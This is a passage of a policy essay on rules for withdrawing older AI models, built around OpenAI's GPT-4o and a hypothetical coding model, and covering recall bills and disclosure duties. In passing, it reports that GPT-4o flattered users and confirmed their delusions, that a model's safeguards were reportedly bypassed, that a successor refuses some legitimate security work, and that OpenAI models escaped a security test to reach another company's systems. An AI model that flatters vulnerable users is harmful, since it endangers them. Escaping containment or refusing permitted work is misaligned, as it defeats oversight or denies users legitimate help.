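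But the argument depends on what OpenAI knew in August 2025. The company said it brought GPT-4o back in response to subscribers' feedback. It had not removed the model over a safety finding, so bringing it back didn't reverse one. Limiting it to subscribers also exposed fewer people than restoring it for everyone would have. The Raine family didn't sue until the end of that month, about two weeks after GPT-4o returned.

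OpenAI's conduct over the following weeks may be harder to defend. By the end of October it had been sued over a teenager's death, its own figures showed that an updated GPT-5 handled conversations about suicide much better, and it had built a router on the premise that newer models were safer for people in distress. It still let subscribers choose GPT-4o until February 2026. Internal documents could show whether its staff considered withdrawing the model during that time and, if so, why they decided against it.

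## Rules for deciding when to withdraw

People briefed on OpenAI's decision to retire GPT-4o said officials wanted to drop the model partly because the company had found its potential for harm difficult to contain. Their account appears in *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model*, a Wall Street Journal report from February 2026 carried by To Vima. Safety was therefore probably one of the reasons for the retirement, although OpenAI's public reasons suggested that any gain in safety was a by-product of a commercial decision. The report doesn't reveal whether the company followed a rule or, if it did, what the rule was.

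A developer in OpenAI's position could choose among five rules, which differ in what triggers a withdrawal and in whose losses count.

### Automatic withdrawal

The simplest rule requires a developer to withdraw a model as soon as it offers a safer successor, even if the old model has loyal users or brings in subscription income. If OpenAI had followed this rule, it would have removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT by late October 2025, when it published evidence that an updated GPT-5 handled conversations about suicide better. Subscribers would have lost access more than three months earlier than they did.

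Etienne Brisson, who founded a victim-support group called the Human Line Project, called GPT-4o's retirement overdue. To Vima reports that the group has compiled about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o. That count is weak evidence that GPT-4o was worse than other models, because it was ChatGPT's main model for over a year and would dominate almost any list of complaints. Brisson objected to the harm GPT-4o did, and someone can share that objection without supporting the withdrawal of every model that has a safer successor.

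A general rule of withdrawing a model whenever a safer successor exists is hard to defend because it ignores what users lose. It would force every business using the model to rebuild its software even if the successor were only slightly safer, and developers now release successors every few months. Some users also don't move to the successor. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people preparing their own substitutes before the model was withdrawn. If enough people do this, withdrawal can fail to reduce harm overall.

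Automatic withdrawal could also discourage developers from publishing safety gains. Under such a rule, OpenAI's October comparison would have obliged it to remove a model that subscribers were paying for. A developer facing this might not run the comparison, or might describe the change only as an improvement in personality. It would still have some reason to advertise a safer product. Outsiders such as Keeman and Keeman can also test both models through the API, but they can't measure what happens in real conversations. Making the comparison compulsory would stop developers from staying silent, but they would still design the tests and have a strong reason to design ones that showed no difference.

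### Full replacement

The FDA's reasoning about terfenadine suggests a more demanding rule. The developer withdraws the older model when the successor gives every group of users essentially the same benefit and has a record in real use, and when lesser measures still leave a serious risk. Users then lose little from the withdrawal, and the developer has already tried the alternatives.

This rule delays withdrawal, and people may come to harm while the developer collects evidence about the successor, as they did with the diabetes drug troglitazone. The first condition is also too strict if "essentially the same benefit" is read literally, because a developer would then almost never withdraw a model. No AI model can replace its predecessor as exactly as fexofenadine replaced terfenadine, and someone will always prefer the old one.

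Under a workable rule, developers would judge a successor by what people can still do after they switch, and would not require the two models to feel alike. The FDA judged the replacements for older inhalers and powdered gloves in much this way. By that standard, users missing GPT-4o's tone would not prevent its withdrawal. Good evidence that some autistic people manage daily life better with GPT-4o than with any other available model would be a reason to keep it available to them, but not to everyone.

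For each group of users, let *a* be the harm to those users that switching would prevent, *t* the harm it would prevent to other people, and *b* the benefit the users would lose. Under the strict version of the rule, the developer may withdraw the model only if *b* is close to zero in every group. Under the workable version, the developer withdraws it from any group for which *a* + *t* is greater than *b*.

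Withdrawal can do much more good if the developer can tell the groups apart. Suppose that 95 of every 100 users each avoid 3 units of harm by switching and lose 1 unit of benefit, while the other 5 each avoid 3 units and lose 20. These numbers are invented, and *t* is set to zero. Withdrawing the model from everyone produces a net gain of 105 units, while withdrawing it only from the 95 produces 190. No real unit measures both a prevented suicide and a lost companion, so the comparison can't settle a close case, but it does show that the developer needs to find out which users would lose more than they gain by switching.

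A rule that lets developers withdraw a model when the losses are minor is more workable than a stricter one, but it is easier to abuse, because a developer that wants to save money can call any loss minor. Users or an outside reviewer would need some way to challenge that judgement.

### Closing the model to new users

A developer could instead close the older model to new users once a safer successor meets their needs. Existing users could stay, with continued monitoring and help moving to the successor. Medtronic and the FDA did something similar with the HVAD heart pump. OpenAI has a milder policy that lets Enterprise and Edu customers switch on certain older models for "a limited transition period" if their work relies on them.

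The developer can act on fairly weak evidence under this rule because new users have no habits or software to give up. If the successor later turns out to be no safer, the decision will have done little harm. The number of people exposed to the older model should also fall over time.

Closing a model only to new users does not protect the people already using it. "There are a lot of people still in their delusion," Brisson told the Journal. The rule would leave those people with the model that may be reinforcing the delusion, possibly for years. Closing the model to new users therefore makes more sense as a first step, with a final shutdown date, than as a permanent arrangement.

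### Informed choice

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came close to endorsing a fourth rule, that developers should keep an older model available to adults who know its risks and choose it anyway. He said in a livestreamed question session that GPT-4o was causing some users harm "that they really didn't want", but promised that paying adults would keep access, at least for now. That access ended about three and a half months later, though OpenAI's January 2026 announcement of the withdrawal still referred to "the principle of treating adults like adults".

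Some users had strong reasons to want that choice. Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt and later helped him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents. His account can't show what another model would have done. But a company that overrides his judgement should have better grounds than a general belief that people like him are mistaken. Adults are allowed to take risks such as drinking and climbing mountains, and most people who used GPT-4o probably came to no serious harm.

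Users' choice is a weaker reason to keep an older model available if they can't assess its risks. Subscribers who chose GPT-4o in August 2025 did so two months before OpenAI published its safety comparison. Someone whose delusion the model has been confirming may read a warning as further proof that the company is hiding something. The developer also has to keep children from using the model. OpenAI had introduced age prediction in most markets by January 2026, but it will sometimes misjudge a user's age.

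Informed choice also leaves out third parties. Attorneys General (2025), a joint letter to 13 AI companies, listed deaths that reports had linked to chatbots. In one case, a 56-year-old man in Connecticut killed his 83-year-old mother and himself. Whether or not the chatbot contributed, his mother had not chosen to take the risk. An informed user can weigh *a* against *b*, but has no authority to accept *t* for others. The user's choice therefore deserves some weight for a companion chatbot, where most of the expected harm probably falls on the user, but less for a model that helps people break into computers, where almost all of it falls on strangers.

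### A fixed safety floor

The fifth rule requires withdrawing any model that falls below a minimum standard of safe behaviour, set by the developer or an authority. A model that meets the standard can stay deployed, however much safer the newest one is.

The attorneys general come close to this position. They asked companies that "cannot stem dangerous sycophantic or delusional outputs" from a chatbot to recall it, without requiring that a replacement exist. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a more formal system in which an AI product needs a licence to operate. Assessors would score it from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control, and how well its records support an audit. A product with a low score on any of the five would be refused a licence, and for safety-critical uses the low end of each score's estimated range would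 also have to pass. Authorities could revoke the licence after a serious incident.

The licence would cover a particular use in a particular jurisdiction, so invoice software running on GPT-4o might pass even if a companion app running on the same model failed. Saparning's formula defines the risk score as expected harm but approves only products with high scores, so the score presumably has to be reversed.

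A minimum safety standard protects people even when no safer model exists, and it doesn't penalise a developer for improving quickly. Businesses would also know what a model has to do to remain available. But Saparning leaves the hardest part, setting the thresholds, to each jurisdiction.

A dispute in June 2026 shows what can happen when the standard for withdrawal is unclear. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic shut off both models for everyone to comply. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details, but the company understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor software flaws, which other companies' models could find without any bypass. It also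 said that no developer can yet block every such method, so the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and the government may have known more than it disclosed, but the objection is still serious. To change anything, a floor must remove some current models, but one that demanded perfect safeguards would remove every capable model.

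How high the floor should be also depends on what developers know how to build. Requiring a chatbot to recognise nearly every suicidal user might have been unreasonable in 2024, but it may be reasonable once several models can do it. An authority that raises the floor as models improve will end up withdrawing older models because safer ones exist. This has an advantage over automatic withdrawal because it would apply to the whole industry at once and with notice.

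### The rules applied to three cases

Two of the three cases concern GPT-4o, because the evidence changed between August 2025 and February 2026. In the third, which is hypothetical, customers use an older coding model through an API, and attackers sometimes use it to write malware. Its successor is harder to misuse, but it formats its answers differently and refuses some legitimate security work, so customers' systems stop working when they switch.

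| Rule | GPT-4o, August 2025 | GPT-4o, February 2026 | Coding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic withdrawal | Keep until tests show that GPT-5 is safer | Withdraw from ChatGPT and the API | Withdraw now |
| Full replacement, workable version | Keep and add safeguards | Withdraw from ChatGPT and companion apps | Keep while the developer fixes the successor |
| Closing to new users | Let all existing users stay, paying or not | Let existing subscribers stay | Let existing customers stay |
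| Informed choice | Keep for adults, with a warning | Keep for adults, with OpenAI's comparison | Keep for any informed customer |
| Fixed safety floor | Depends on the floor, which GPT-5 might also fail | Withdraw if safeguards can't bring it up to the floor | Keep if misuse stays within the limit |

None of the rules clearly supports how OpenAI handled GPT-4o in August 2025. GPT-5 had no record in public use and did badly in OpenAI's hardest mental health tests. A mental health floor high enough to exclude GPT-4o might also have excluded GPT-5, leaving ChatGPT's users with neither. OpenAI reversed the removal within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The restoration came closest to following the informed choice rule, but users didn't get the information that rule requires. It also gave access to new subscribers but not to free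 users who had relied on the model for a year.

By February 2026 the case for withdrawing GPT-4o from ChatGPT was much stronger. Updated successors had been in use for four months, and OpenAI had been routing sensitive conversations away from GPT-4o for about as long. If officials were right that the model's harms remained difficult to contain, the third condition for full replacement was met. But that conclusion comes from unnamed people describing internal meetings, and OpenAI has not published any measurement of how well the router worked. The same reasoning would have applied to companion apps built on GPT-4o.

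Informed choice is a bad rule in the coding case, because the attacker is also an informed customer. Automatic withdrawal isn't obviously right either. If a hospital's scheduling software runs on the older model, switching that model off overnight could hurt patients. The successor may also refuse work that defenders need. The method that apparently prompted the June order against Anthropic was to ask Fable to read code and fix its flaws, which Anthropic says defenders do every day. The company also acknowledged that many users found Fable's safeguards too broad.

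The developer should close the older coding model to new customers, check who the existing ones are, add filters against misuse and set a shutdown date a few months away. Existing accounts would still need monitoring, since attackers can steal them. Software that breaks in the switch is mostly a temporary loss that notice and technical help can fix. When judging whether the successor provides the same benefit, the developer should therefore count only what customers would still lack after a reasonable time to adapt. That might include security work the successor refuses to do, but it should not include a changed answer format.

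### Who should decide

The developer is the only party that can act within hours, and it has the records of what its models did. OpenAI reversed an update that made GPT-4o too flattering within four days of releasing it, faster than any regulator could have acted.

But the developer has money at stake whichever way it decides. People involved in training GPT-4o told the Journal that OpenAI had credited the model with big jumps in ChatGPT's daily users in 2024 and 2025. By early 2026, access to it required a subscription of at least $20 a month. Keeping an old model, however, ties up expensive computers and can attract lawsuits. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that a company that pulls a model as a precaution may lose ground to rivals that don't. The developer's interests can therefore lead it to keep a dangerous model or drop a useful one, and outsiders can't easily tell which is happening.

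Companies rarely withdraw AI products after something goes wrong. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,060 incidents in a public database of AI harms. The organisation responsible made a public statement in 51% of them, but only 4% led to the end of a product or feature. Many of the incidents probably didn't warrant a withdrawal, and the database relies mainly on news reports, so it can miss unpublicised withdrawals. A language model sorted the incidents, and it matched human coders on the type of action 87% of the time. Even so, the 4% figure gives little reason to expect companies to withdraw products too readily.

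An outside body would earn nothing from the model, but it can still make mistakes. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the June order unprecedented. The government lifted it after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, and customers regained access on 1 July. They had lost access for almost three weeks without a published reason. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

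A sensible division of authority would let the developer act first in an emergency and decide on routine retirements. An outside body could demand the developer's records, review a decision to keep a model with a known serious fault, and order a withdrawal if necessary. Users harmed by the loss of a model should be able to take their evidence to the same body, because otherwise it would hear mostly about the dangers of keeping models.

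Some changes don't need a new agency. The attorneys general asked companies to separate safety decisions from the pursuit of revenue, make named executives responsible, and accept independent audits that regulators can read. A safety team inside the company would still depend on its employer for pay. But if the company needed that team's approval to bring back a withdrawn model, a day of angry messages from subscribers would be less likely to determine whether the model returned.

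### Proposals for recall powers

A coalition of 42 attorneys general (Connecticut Attorney General, *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025) asked companies for "well-documented recall procedures" for chatbots and gave them until 16 January 2026 to commit to its requests. The coalition could not order a recall by letter, but it warned that companies without adequate safeguards might be breaking existing state laws.

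Members of Congress introduced two bills with binding powers on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a security test and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) puts the maximum penalty for defying a shutdown order at $20 million a day.

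The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the emergency power to the commerce secretary instead. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, the secretary would need a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk to issue an order. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only on a new finding. The developer would get a fast hearing at which the government would have to prove its case. These protections address much of what Anthropic complained about in June.

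Neither bill is designed for a model like GPT-4o. The FRONTIER Act sets much the same threshold for a catastrophic risk as California's transparency law, so separate suicides would not meet it. A coding model could meet the threshold if it gave attackers enough help with a cyberweapon.

The FRONTIER Act treats a developer's precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a test that suits the choice between an old model and a new one. If a successor provides nearly all of the old model's benefits, an authority could count only the small extra benefit of keeping the old model, as the FDA did when it rejected terfenadine. But the text doesn't specify whether to measure benefits this way, and the bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

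Draft rules from March 2026 would let the European Commission inspect a model's weights, source code and hosting systems when it enforces the AI Act (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*). The Commission could then test an old model and its successor itself instead of relying on the developer's comparison. Developers would have at least 14 days to answer preliminary findings. That is reasonable when a risk is disputed, but if people are dying it is far too long, and the developer would still have to act before the Commission does.

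In a commentary, the Canary Institute suggests another kind of outside body, modelled on the US agency that investigates plane crashes. It could compel companies to hand over documents, a power the FRONTIER Act doesn't provide. It would have been useful in the GPT-4o case even without the power to recall models, because the main unanswered question is whether OpenAI's safeguards were working.

### Publishing comparisons and explaining decisions

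The attorneys general also asked companies to publish safety test results before each release, including results on flattery and delusion. Those results would cover the new model, but people need results for both models from the same tests to judge whether the old one should stay. Neither the letter nor the FRONTIER Act clearly requires that. The extra cost of testing the old model would be modest while the developer is still running both.

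A useful comparison would test each product with its usual safeguards on, report the worst conversations as well as the average results, and list what the successor does worse. The result should not trigger withdrawal automatically, since that would again give developers an incentive to hide safety gains. An auditor should help choose the tests, because a developer can make either model look good by choosing which situations to test.

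If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, states could no longer require developers to disclose tests for catastrophic risks. A state could probably still require comparisons of how models respond to lonely or suicidal users, because the bill restricts state disclosure laws only on catastrophic risks and allows laws that protect children.

Developers should also have to explain why they keep or restore a model they know is less safe. The attorneys general came closest to proposing this when they asked companies to keep a public log of incidents and corrections and to notify users exposed to harmful replies, but neither measure would make a company defend leaving a model in place. Wu counted the Keep4o protesters' demands and found that many users want such explanations too.

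The explanation for keeping an older model available could fit on a page. It would cover the model's known weaknesses, how it compares with its successor, who may use it and with what safeguards, and when the developer will review the decision. The developer's lawyers would resist, because anyone suing the developer could quote it. A legislature could reduce this risk by letting the developer give the full version to a regulator in confidence and publish a summary, though the summary might then contain very little.

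In January 2026, more than five months after restoring GPT-4o, OpenAI explained why it had done so but did not mention safety. A duty to explain the decision in August would have required OpenAI to disclose whether, before restoring the model, anyone had compared how GPT-4o and GPT-5 responded to a suicidal user.
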